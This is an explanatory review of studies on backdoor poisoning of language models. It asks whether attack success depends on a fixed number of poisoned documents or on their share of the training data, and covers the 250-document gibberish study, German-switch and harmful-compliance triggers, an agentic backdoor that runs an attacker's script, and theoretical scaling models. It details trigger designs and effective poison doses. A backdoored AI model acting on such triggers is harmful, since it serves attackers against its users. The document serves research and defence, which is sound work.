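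A developer who follows the rule doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because only the sum affects the outcome. But for a small model trained on far more data than the rule prescribes, c matters by itself. Estimating c requires training models of the same size on different amounts of data, which Souly and colleagues did for their two smallest sizes.

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. Because the data and the poison were the same for every size, this design can separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size. Larger models were more vulnerable to one attack, in which a trigger makes the model repeat the private text in its prompt. The other attacks showed no clear pattern. However, the largest model got only about 14 tokens per parameter, compared with about 166 for the smallest,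 and this difference in training could have affected the results.

Zhang and colleagues' design cannot estimate c, because n never changed. They lowered the share of poisoned tokens in tenfold steps from 0.1% to 0.0001%, and each step also cut the amount of poison tenfold. The lowest rate at which the gibberish backdoor clearly worked was 0.001%, or a million poisoned tokens. Those tokens would fill about 595 documents as long as those of Souly and colleagues, or 5,000 chats of 200 tokens each. The next step down was 100,000 tokens, so the smallest effective dose could lie anywhere between 100,000 and a million tokens.

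The two rules make very different predictions for a longer training run. Take the full OLMo dataset, which has roughly 2 trillion tokens. If the fraction governs success, an attacker would need 20 million poisoned tokens to match the 0.001% result, but if the count governs, 1 million would still be enough. The published experiment fits both predictions equally well.

The regression also assumes that poison has the same effect, b, at every model size. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found otherwise for the loss of general quality that an availability attack causes. They compared poisoned language models with matched clean ones and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text,

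Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1.

The results roughly followed Δ = C × ε^a, which is a straight line with slope a on log-log axes. But C and a both changed during training, and both were higher in larger models at a standard point in training. The same poisoning rate can therefore do different amounts of damage. A model-size term that only shifts the line up or down would not capture the change in slope, so the regression would need a term that lets b vary with M.

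Their theory shows where a fraction rule comes from and why it can fail. With unlimited data, training on a mixture minimises

(1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × poison loss,

where *loss* is the prediction error that training tries to reduce. Neither k nor n appears in this expression, so only the fraction can matter. For small ε, the model's parameters shift by an amount proportional to ε. Because the clean loss was at its minimum before the shift, it rises in proportion to ε², and doubling the rate should quadruple the damage.

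The language models did not follow this square law. To explain how other exponents can arise, Halder and colleagues analysed a simplified linear model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A number q describes how rare those examples are. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)), where ε is the poisoning rate. If data is plentiful relative to the parameters, damage grows as ε^(2−2/q). With q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so doubling the poisoning rate multiplies the damage by about 1.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

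## Experiments that fix the number of poisoned documents

In 2025, Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents and added clean data, so the poisoning rate fell as the training sets grew. Besides the 250-document experiments, their study covers a second pretraining attack and three fine-tuning attacks. Two 2026 studies, one by Halder and colleagues and one by Graf and colleagues, still set the amount of poison as a share of the training data.

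Researchers had reported poison counts before. In 2023, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, showed that 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples could make a language model treat a chosen phrase as negative. But Souly and colleagues reviewed this and other fine-tuning attacks and found that none of the teams had tested how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

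### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Twelve configurations paired each model size with each poison count and used the amount of training data prescribed by the Chinchilla rule. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which added another 12. They ran each of the 24 configurations with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

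The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and a backdoored model would follow it with gibberish. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could test for it at any point during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is hard to measure until someone has fine-tuned the model to write code.

Souly and colleagues tested each model at regular intervals on 300 ordinary passages. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text had visibly deteriorated.

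No model learned the backdoor reliably from 100 documents. With 250 or 500, models of every size learned it, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The table gives approximate values from Anthropic's published charts for the models trained with 250 poisoned documents.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training completed when the effect began | Poisoned documents seen by then | Rise in perplexity near the end |
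|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 75% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 45% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

The smallest model learned the backdoor last and showed the weakest effect, even though its training data had the highest poisoning rate. If dilution protected models, the 13-billion-parameter model should have been the hardest to poison.

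With 500 poisoned documents, the differences between model sizes nearly disappeared. The effect began in all four models after 20–25% of training, when they had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The final rise in perplexity was between about 355 and 460. For the three larger models, doubling the number of poisoned documents made the backdoor appear earlier but did not make it stronger at the end of training.

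### How precise the figure of 250 is

The researchers tried only three poison counts. Since 100 documents failed and 250 worked, the smallest sufficient number could lie anywhere between the two.

The threshold may be below 200 poisoned documents, because the training curves show that the effect usually began before a model had seen that many. But a model that is 60% of the way through training and has seen 150 of its 250 poisoned documents is not equivalent to a finished model trained on 150, because the finished model would have seen them spread through more clean text. Only complete runs with 125, 150 or 200 poisoned documents would locate the threshold.

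The wide gap between 100 and 250 also limits what we can conclude about scaling from the finished runs. Poisoning the 600-million-parameter models took more than 100 documents, and poisoning the 13-billion-parameter models took at most 250. The required number therefore grew by a factor of less than 2.5, if it grew at all, while the training data grew by a factor of nearly 22. If the required number follows a power of the dataset size, the exponent is below 0.3.

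If an attack needed a fixed fraction of the training data, the exponent would be 1, and the largest models would have needed at least 2,200 poisoned documents. The results rule that out by a wide margin, but they don't rule out slow growth. With an exponent of 0.3, a hundredfold increase in data would quadruple the number of poisoned documents needed, from 250 to about 1,000. The training curves show no sign of such growth, since the smallest model was the slowest to learn.

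The experiment also cannot show whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the number of poisoned tokens or the number of training steps that included poison. All the poisoned documents followed one recipe, so 250 documents always meant about 420,000 tokens and probably close to 250 separate training steps. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee a place in the training data for one web page could make the page bigger. None of the 72 runs tested whether one very long page would work as well as 250 shorter ones.

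### Half and double the data

In the main runs, model size and the amount of clean text grew together. The runs with half and double the data changed the amount of clean text without changing the model.

The 600-million-parameter model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter model on 20, 40 or 80 billion. In every case 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded. One comparison is enough to refute a pure fraction rule for the smaller model:

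- 100 documents in 6 billion tokens, or 16.7 per billion, failed.
- 250 documents in 24 billion tokens, or 10.4 per billion, succeeded.

The attack on the model failed at the higher poisoning rate but succeeded at the lower one. The same happened with the 2-billion-parameter model, where the attack failed at 5 poisoned documents per billion tokens and succeeded at 3.1.

These runs are less informative about whether the required count grows slowly with the dataset, because the amount of data varied only fourfold. If the count grew with the square root of the dataset, it might rise from 120 to 240 over this range, so 100 documents would still always fail and 250 would still always work. However, the training curves make a doubling look unlikely. With all three amounts of data, the effect began after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smaller model and roughly 100 to 200 in the larger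 one.

The runs also use only about 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, far fewer than released models of this size typically get. Souly and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data for their two largest sizes, so the evidence that clean data has little effect at a fixed model size comes from models of at most 2 billion parameters.

### A backdoor that switches to German

Gibberish is easy to plant because the model only has to stop producing sensible text. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a second backdoor, which makes a model continue an English text in German. The output stays coherent, and success is still easy to score. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests would have been more worrying, but nobody can measure one during pretraining, because a model that has only been pretrained continues harmful text anyway.

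To save computing power, the researchers used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia instead of training new models for this test. Pythia is an open family of language models whose developers published intermediate checkpoints and everything needed to resume training from them. To poison a text of 2,048 tokens, the researchers inserted three Latin-sounding words at a random point and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

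The researchers resumed training from the halfway point, after 71,000 batches of 1,024 texts each. In runs of 300 batches, they varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. When they plotted the attack's success against the number of poisoned texts seen so far, the results for different rates largely overlapped. Models learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned texts, even though reaching that number took 50 times as many texts in total at the lowest rate as at the highest.

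This is good evidence that the spacing of the poison matters little over a short stretch of training. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the whole training set's size, because even 300 batches are only 0.4% of the 71,000 the model had already processed.

#### How the poison is arranged in batches

In a related set of runs, Souly and colleagues varied how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth) and what share of that batch was poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%). The spacing of the batches again made little difference, but the model needed more poisoned texts in total when more of each batch was poisoned.

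A half-poisoned batch contains 512 poisoned texts, and a batch with 10% poison contains about 102. After roughly 1,000 poisoned texts, the model has therefore updated its parameters on poisoned batches twice in the first case and ten times in the second. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of these updates. The distinction hardly matters for an attack through scattered web pages, because poisoned pages would rarely share a batch.

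#### Clean data before and after the poison

The researchers also took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into training and trained each on up to 10 entirely poisoned batches. They used the same low learning rate for all three, so that only the amount of earlier training differed. The attack reached a high success rate on every checkpoint after four batches. When they repeated the test with each checkpoint's original learning rate, the attack needed about the same number of batches, though results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

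Earlier clean data therefore gave no visible protection over a fourfold range. However, four batches contain 4,096 poisoned texts, many more than 250. The two figures come from experiments with different behaviours, learning rates and arrangements of poison, so neither is a correction of the other.

Clean data that came after the poison weakened the backdoor but also made it more precise. Souly and colleagues gave the last checkpoint five poisoned batches and then finished its original training schedule with about 1,000 clean ones. Attack success fell quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches. *Near-trigger accuracy*, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally, had dropped during poisoning and recovered quickly.

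Souly and colleagues also tracked three backdoors through at least 1,700 further clean batches. All three began with nearly perfect success but faded at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had arranged the poison. One faded faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers drew no general rule about what makes a backdoor last.

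### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. They varied the size of the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, repeated each setting five times and reported the median. The language model GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and making the dataset 100 times larger had little effect.

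This result is narrower than it sounds because of what the clean data contained. For every poisoned example, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. With 100 poisoned examples, the two extreme datasets looked like this.

| | Smallest dataset | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with trigger, harmful answer | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful request without trigger, refusal | 100 | 100 |
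| Harmless request, ordinary answer | 800 | 99,800 |

The experiment increased only the number of harmless examples. It shows that adding a lot of unrelated data barely weakens the backdoor, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer added 10,000 ordinary refusals. More refusals might not help, because Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean examples of the same kind as the poison, but without the trigger, can strengthen a backdoor.

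A test on GPT-3.5-turbo partly fills this gap. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach the model to answer in German when a question ended with the trigger. The clean examples were also questions, answered in English, so the clean data closely resembled the poison. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That was 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weakest for the largest dataset, because cost limited the researchers to one run for most poison counts.

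They also repeated the harmful-request attack on GPT-3.5. Dataset size again mattered little, but the attack needed more poison than it did on Llama. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the difference could come from the learning rate, the fine-tuning method or the size of the model.

#### Learning rate and order

The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. OpenAI's service lets users multiply its standard learning rate. In the German task with 1,000 examples, the attack on GPT-3.5 needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success with a multiplier of 1, but only 20 with a multiplier of 16. The attack on Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. A count such as 50 or 90 therefore depends on the training settings, and an attacker who does not know them cannot be sure how many poisoned examples are needed.

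The order of the data mattered too. In the main experiments, Souly and colleagues spread the poison at random through the fine-tuning set. They also tried putting all the harmful requests, with and without the trigger, at the beginning or end of Llama's training.

When the harmful requests came first, training on the harmless examples that followed gradually weakened the backdoor. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how much poison was in the training data.

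Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the beginning of training but not at the end, where 100 or more worked well. Planting the backdoor also took more poisoned examples after training on 10,000 harmless examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation, but they suggest that the earlier training made the backdoor harder to learn. If the learning rate declined steadily towards zero, poison at the end failed because the model was hardly learning by then.

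Clean data thus clearly affected Llama when it came in one block before or after the poison. The near-constant count applies to poison mixed in at random, which is the most plausible case for an attacker who cannot control the order of training.

### What the fitted equations predict

Souly and colleagues used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for formulas, to find one equation for each of three experiments. The last two columns below give the poison count k at which each formula predicts 80% success.

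| Experiment | Formula for the success rate | k at n = 1,000 | k at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmful requests | 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k) | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| GPT-3.5, German | (2/n)^(0.9^k) | 31.6 | 36.8 |
| Pythia, German | 0.0047^(0.37^k) | 3.2 | 3.2 |

For Llama, setting the success rate to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives

0.86^k = ln(0.86/0.8) ÷ ln n.

With n = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.0723 ÷ 6.91 = 0.0105, and k = ln(0.0105) ÷ ln(0.86), or about 30. With n = 100,000, ln n rises to 11.5 and k to about 34. A hundredfold increase in data therefore adds only 3 or 4 poisoned examples, because k depends on n only through ln(ln n). Here ln n grows by a factor of 1.67, which raises k by ln(1.67) ÷ ln(1/0.86), or 3.4.

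The same calculation for GPT-3.5 adds about 5 examples, but the formula predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, while the experiment took 50 to 90. The mismatch is probably due to rounding. The published formula gives the base of the inner power as 0.9, which could be rounded from anything between 0.85 and 0.95, and small changes in the base change the result a lot. A base of 0.94 would give 54 examples for the smallest dataset and 63 for the largest, which fits the experiment. The hundredfold increase in dataset size would then add about 9 examples instead of 5, which is still very few.

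The Pythia formula gives 80% success at k = 3.2. Souly and colleagues describe k as the number of poisoned samples, but the model needed thousands of poisoned texts. The formula makes sense if k counts fully poisoned batches, since 3.2 batches are about 3,300 texts and the formula then gives 90% success after four batches, in line with the checkpoint experiment. A reader who took k to be a number of documents would underestimate the poison needed by a factor of about 1,000.

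There is little reason to trust the exact shape of these curves. With no poison, the Llama formula gives a success rate of 0.86/n, so a clean model's rate would fall 100-fold if its dataset grew 100-fold, and nothing in the experiment supports that. Souly and colleagues also set the program to favour formulas that included n, so the appearance of n in the first two formulas is not evidence that dataset size matters. They caution that many formulas fit equally well within the tested range and that small changes to the data could produce different ones.

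### Training against the backdoor

Developers normally post-train a pretrained model before releasing it. To imitate this, Souly and colleagues used German answers as a stand-in for harmful behaviour and trained their poisoned models to answer German questions in English.

Two versions of GPT-3.5 had learned the German backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000. About 100 corrective examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, but not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples removed the backdoor almost completely, whether or not the researchers had first taught the model to follow instructions with another 52,000 examples.

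This test favoured the defender, because the corrective examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who did not suspect a language-switching backdoor would have no reason to include them. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 gibberish models through post-training, so the 250-document result applies to models at the end of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training, but the smallest amount of poison that clearly worked in their experiments was more than twice as much text as the 250 documents.

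Souly and colleagues therefore limit their claims to simple behaviours and to models of up to 13 billion parameters. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that in earlier work, planting insecure code or bypassing safety guardrails had proved harder than producing gibberish. Two later studies tested other behaviours.

### A backdoor made of the word "Sure"

In *The 'Sure' Trap* (November 2025), Tan, Huang and Li reported a fine-tuning attack whose training examples contain no harmful answers. They added a single trigger word, such as "xylophone", to harmful requests and paired each request with the answer "Sure". They then tested whether the model would go on to answer new harmful requests that contained the trigger.

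One study fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. As the number of poisoned examples rose from 20 to 50, the share of triggered answers that began with "Sure" climbed to nearly 100%. The share of triggered answers that were harmful levelled off at 60–80% once the number passed about 50. Without the trigger, less than 15% of the smaller model's answers were harmful. The threshold was similar for both model sizes and all dataset sizes.

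The study supports a near-constant count for another behaviour, but it is not a fully independent test because Tan and colleagues copied much of the earlier design, including the learning rate and the equal number of refusals without the trigger. Their results therefore also concern unrelated clean data, but over a tenfold range instead of a hundredfold one.

With more than about 50 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5, by contrast, answered nearly every triggered request with "Sure" and then stopped. The poison reliably changed the model's behaviour, but the rate of harmful answers was close to zero. Whether 50 examples were enough therefore depends on whether success means changing the model's behaviour or making it give harmful answers.

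Tan and colleagues also removed every harmful request from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless questions. The models needed about 150 poisoned examples, three times as many as before, to reliably begin their answers with "Sure", and the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered requests. This version also dropped the matched refusals, so the higher threshold could come from the change in the poison, the missing refusals or both. Either way, the kind of training data changed the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the amount of training data did.

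### A harder behaviour in pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tried 250 documents with a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to work as agents that issue computer commands. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, had also worked on the original 250-document study.

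Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data. They then put each model through three stages of clean post-training and tested the finished agent. They counted the attack as successful on a request if at least one of the agent's 32 attempts contained the malicious command. The table shows the results for a trigger made of rare punctuation marks.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
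|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With a more natural trigger, a file path containing the word "anthropic", 250 poisoned documents gave 0% at all three sizes, and 2,500 gave 0% at the two sizes tested.

The last row of the table fits neither the count rule nor the fraction rule, because success rises from left to right and then falls. Each entry comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the pattern. When Hu and colleagues trained the largest model three times with a higher dose of poison (0.1% of all tokens), success ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

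Document length explains only part of the difference from the gibberish experiments. The poisoning rates that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200 tokens per document, so their 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many as in the gibberish experiments. But when they used 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, they had slightly more poisoned text than the gibberish experiments and still saw almost no successes.

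Two differences remain. Running a specific command is harder to learn than producing random text, and Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured it before. Putting models with the 250-document gibberish backdoor through the same post-training would help separate the two explanations.

The wording of the poison also had a large effect. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others stated the link between the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. With the file-path trigger and 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the attack success rate in the largest model was 92.7% for the prose documents and 3.2% for the imitation conversations. Any minimum number of poisoned documents therefore applies only to the way those documents were written.

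The results on model size are consistent with the gibberish experiments. With the prose documents, the same trigger and the same 100 billion tokens of training data, average success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model was less than a third the size of the 13-billion-parameter models in the 250-document study.

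## Why a fixed number can be enough, and when clean data changes the outcome

A fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough because ordinary text contains almost no evidence about the trigger. If the trigger string appears only in poisoned documents, the model can learn what follows it only from those documents, and adding more clean documents provides no counterexamples.

A small calculation shows why the trigger matters. Let b be the strength of the planted behaviour, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete), and suppose training picks the b with the smallest total squared error. Without a trigger, poisoned and clean examples have the same kind of input. The k poisoned ones pull b towards 1 and the other n − k pull it towards 0:

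k(1 − b)² + (n − k)b².

The minimum is at b = k/n, so the poisoning rate determines the result. With a trigger, the clean examples drop out, because none of them contains it. What still holds b down is the tendency of training to leave a model close to where it started, which we can write as a penalty worth c examples:

k(1 − b)² + cb².

Now the minimum is at b = k/(k + c), which does not depend on n. If c = 100, then 100 poisoned examples produce the behaviour at 50% strength and 250 produce it at 71%, however much clean data there is.

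This count rule holds only if c stays the same as the dataset grows. If the penalty is set against the average error per example instead of the total, c grows in proportion to n and the fraction rule applies again. Neural networks do not solve either equation exactly, but there is some reason to expect c to stay stable. In a single pass over the data, each poisoned document contributes to about one training step, and the size of that step depends on the learning rate and batch size, not on the number of other steps. Training steps on clean data can still disturb what the network has stored, because it uses the same parameters for many purposes. That would explain why Souly and colleagues' backdoors slowly faded when training continued on clean data alone.

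Clarke and colleagues came close to testing the trigger's role directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and 19–25% of its answers to other questions were then misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious. When they added 30,000 ordinary instruction examples, the figure fell to 3–6%, about the same as for the original model.

They then kept the 30,000 clean examples but gave the 1,500 poisoned ones a trigger, an opening instruction telling the model that it was malicious. With the trigger, 49–54% of answers were misaligned, compared with 3–5% without it. The trigger's wording may have contributed, because it encourages bad behaviour. A meaningless tag also worked, with 39–44% of answers misaligned, but that test used 6,000 poisoned examples.

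Souly and colleagues add that large models are no safer partly because these models learn more from each example. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) covered 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from less exposure. Faster learning can't explain why doubling the clean data made so little difference to models of the same size, so the explanation based on the trigger must account for most of that result.

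### A solvable model of a backdoor

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a backdoor mathematically in a much simpler learner. Their data form two Gaussian clouds with the same spread, one for each class. The attacker takes a share of one class, shifts those points a distance α in a fixed direction and gives them the other class's label. The shift is the trigger and α is its strength, so a faint stamp on an image would correspond to a small α. The learner minimises squared error on unlimited data.

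Seddik and Seddik compare a linear classifier with one that also has a "quadratic neuron", which measures how far a point lies along one direction and squares the result. They assume this direction is the best one for detecting the trigger. The neuron stands in for *feature learning*, a network's ability to build new detectors during training. The assumption is generous but has some support, since the direction's overlap with the trigger reached 60–95% of the maximum when they let training choose it.

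For small poisoning rates ε, the two classifiers respond differently:

- In the linear classifier, poisoning changes the weight along the trigger direction by an amount proportional to εα. A triggered input lies α further along that direction, so the output changes by about εα².
- In the quadratic neuron, the weight changes by about εα² and the neuron's response to a triggered input is about α², so the output changes by about εα⁴.

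Holding success constant therefore requires

α ∝ ε^(−1/2) for the linear classifier, and α ∝ ε^(−1/4) with feature learning.

If the attacker cuts the poisoning rate by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must become 100 times stronger against the linear classifier but only 10 times stronger against the feature learner. Clean accuracy barely changes in either case, because the loss is proportional to ε².

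To check the theory, Seddik and Seddik fitted Gaussian clouds to pairs of classes from three image collections and trained on 10,000 points drawn from each pair. When they poisoned between 1% and 36% of a class, the measured exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. With 1% poison and α = 1, the attack on MNIST succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it.

The theory explains how very rare poison can work, but it does not predict a constant count. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every scale, and when the trigger strength α is fixed, success in the theory depends only on the poisoned fraction ε. If the count stays fixed while the dataset grows 100-fold, the feature learner needs a trigger about 3.2 times stronger. Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count, but a quarter-power law only reduces the effect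 of dilution.

The poisoned fraction matters again in this theory because clean points also vary along the trigger direction. If their variance in that direction is σ², the clean data act on the linear classifier like a penalty equivalent to about nσ²/α² poisoned examples, which grows with the dataset. The amount of clean data stops mattering only when σ² is zero, as in the simple calculation above. A trigger string that never occurs in ordinary text comes close to that case, but one made of common words would not.

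Seddik and Seddik's formula also implies that the required α is smallest in directions where clean data vary least. However, they describe the formula the opposite way, saying that a direction of large variation is easier for the attacker. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) support the formula in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They proved that, for a related family of classifiers trained with squared loss, the most damaging trigger lies in the direction where clean data vary least.

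Flynn and colleagues also found that a stronger trigger can be worse for the attacker. When they increased its strength in the training data but kept it fixed at test time, attack success rose to a peak and then declined. A model that trains on a very strong trigger probably needs only a small weight to detect it, so it responds weakly to an ordinary one. Seddik and Seddik did not see this decline because they used the same strength in training and testing.

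### When clean data competes with the poison

An attack on an unmodified photograph of an airplane can't use such an empty direction, because other airplane photographs provide evidence for the correct label, and a larger dataset contains more of them.

The *Lethal Dose Conjecture* of Wang and colleagues turns this into a scaling rule. Suppose the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to classify a given input correctly. The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than roughly n/m poisoned examples in a training set of n and still classify that input accurately. The tolerated fraction is therefore at most about 1/m, regardless of the dataset's size.

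In one of the cases for which Wang and colleagues proved the rule, there are m different inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. It needs on the order of m random examples to have a good chance of seeing any particular input. In a training set of n examples, that input appears about n/m times, so an attacker who changes about n/m examples can remove or contradict all of them.

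They also proved the rule for Gaussian clouds and for a problem with k classes and perfect features. In the k-class problem, about k examples are enough to learn, and poisoning about 1/k of the data is enough to defeat any defence. Because 1/k of the data is roughly one class's worth of examples, class share can be a sensible unit for attacks on a single class.

Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting defence, comes within a constant factor of this limit. A defender can split n examples into about n/m parts, each just large enough to train an accurate model. An attacker then has to corrupt about half the parts to change the vote, which takes on the order of n/m poisoned examples.

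The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as insert them, which is more power than someone posting web pages would have. The rule also leaves out constant factors, so it predicts how tolerance grows but not an exact number of poisoned examples.

n/m is an upper limit on the poison that the best possible defence could withstand. Ordinary training may fail with far less, so the 250-document results don't contradict the conjecture. Wang and colleagues also describe earlier results from Gao and colleagues, which suggest that a learner can be defended if the poison count grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant count meets that condition, so in principle more clean data could help a suitable defence resist a fixed number of poisoned examples, even if standard language model training gains little from it.

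The conjecture also implies that data-efficient learning can help the defender. The usual worry is that a model that learns faster can pick up a backdoor from fewer examples, but in a voting defence it also needs less clean data per part, which allows more parts and more votes. By making the individual models more data-efficient, Wang and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned examples the defence could provably withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a collection of traffic signs.

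#### An attack that needs about √n examples

Wang and colleagues mention an older theoretical attack that replaces about √n examples, up to logarithmic factors. It works only if the outcome the attacker wants has a reasonable chance of happening without an attack.

A square root can come from random variation, as it does in coin tosses. The number of heads in n fair tosses typically differs from n/2 by about ½√n, which is 50 in 10,000 tosses and 500 in a million. If random variation of that size sometimes produces the wrong classification, an attacker who replaces a few times that many examples can produce it almost every time.

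The table compares the three rules, taking 100 as the constant count and m = 100 as the number of clean examples a learner needs. The constants are invented, and the percentages are poisoning rates.

| Rule | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 (1%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| √n | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| n/m | 100 (1%) | 10,000 (1%) |

Researchers could not tell these rules apart in an experiment with 10,000 examples, although the rules differ by a factor of 100 at a million examples. For an input that requires 1,000 clean examples to learn, the values in the last row would be 10 and 1,000.

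The older attack does not necessarily refute the conjecture, even though √n is smaller than n/m once n exceeds m². Its starting condition becomes harder to meet as clean data accumulates, because a classifier trained on many times more examples than it needs should rarely misclassify the chosen input by chance. The attacker would then usually have no random error to amplify.

#### Clean data and general habits

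Clean data can also compete with poison in language models when the planted habit has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which one model passed a preference to another through the second model's training data. Replacing a quarter of that data with the output of an unbiased model nearly eliminated the effect. Draganov and colleagues' preference attack also had no trigger, and its effect depended on the fraction of training data that was poisoned.

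Even with a trigger, a small share of poison may not work. Clarke and colleagues also cite Rando and Tramèr, who in 2023 tried to poison the human preference data used in training so that a trigger would make the model comply with any harmful request. The attack failed when they poisoned less than about 5% of that data.

### Loss of general quality

Every clean document helps the model learn to predict ordinary text, so an attack on the model's general quality competes with the whole training set. The poisoning rate, ε, is therefore the natural variable for measuring such an attack. Halder and colleagues use it in their power law for the relative increase in perplexity, Δ = Cε^a.

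They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included simulated chats in which a rare character, repeated ten times, preceded either gibberish or a French translation. These chats resembled backdoor poison, but they studied only the damage to ordinary text. They measured ε as a share of tokens.

The exponent a determines how safely a researcher can extrapolate from a heavily poisoned experiment to a realistic attack. If the poisoning rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the damage falls by a factor of 10,000 when a = 2, by 100 when a = 1, and by only 10 when a = 0.5.

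#### Why smooth models give an exponent of 2

In the calculation without a trigger, poisoning moved the model's behaviour from 0 to b = ε, so the squared error on clean data is b² = ε².

Halder and colleagues proved that the same thing happens under much more general conditions. The loss must be smooth enough to write as a power series, training must reach the minimum of the clean loss when ε is zero, and the loss must curve upwards in every direction from that minimum. The formula for the damage then contains only whole powers of ε, normally starting with ε².

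A model may not be at the minimum of the evaluation loss if it stops training early or trains on text unlike the evaluation text. The damage can then include a term linear in ε, so the exponent a can equal 1. But 1 is a whole number, so this does not explain the fractional exponents in their language models.

#### How rare examples produce fractional exponents

Halder and colleagues' simplified linear model produces fractions because it combines rare, extreme examples with a cut-off τ that adjusts to the amount of poison. The chance that an example is larger than t falls as t^(−q), and the learner clips anything above τ. A higher cut-off preserves more information from rare clean examples but also gives poisoned ones more influence.

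When clean data is plentiful, the resulting error is about

A/τ^(q−1) + Bετ,

where A and B are constants. The first term is the clean information lost to clipping and the second is the influence of the poison. The best cut-off grows as ε^(−1/q), and both terms are then proportional to ε^(1−1/q). The damage is the square of the error, so it grows as ε^(2−2/q). With q = 2, the exponent is 1. As q increases, extreme examples become too rare to matter and the exponent returns towards 2.

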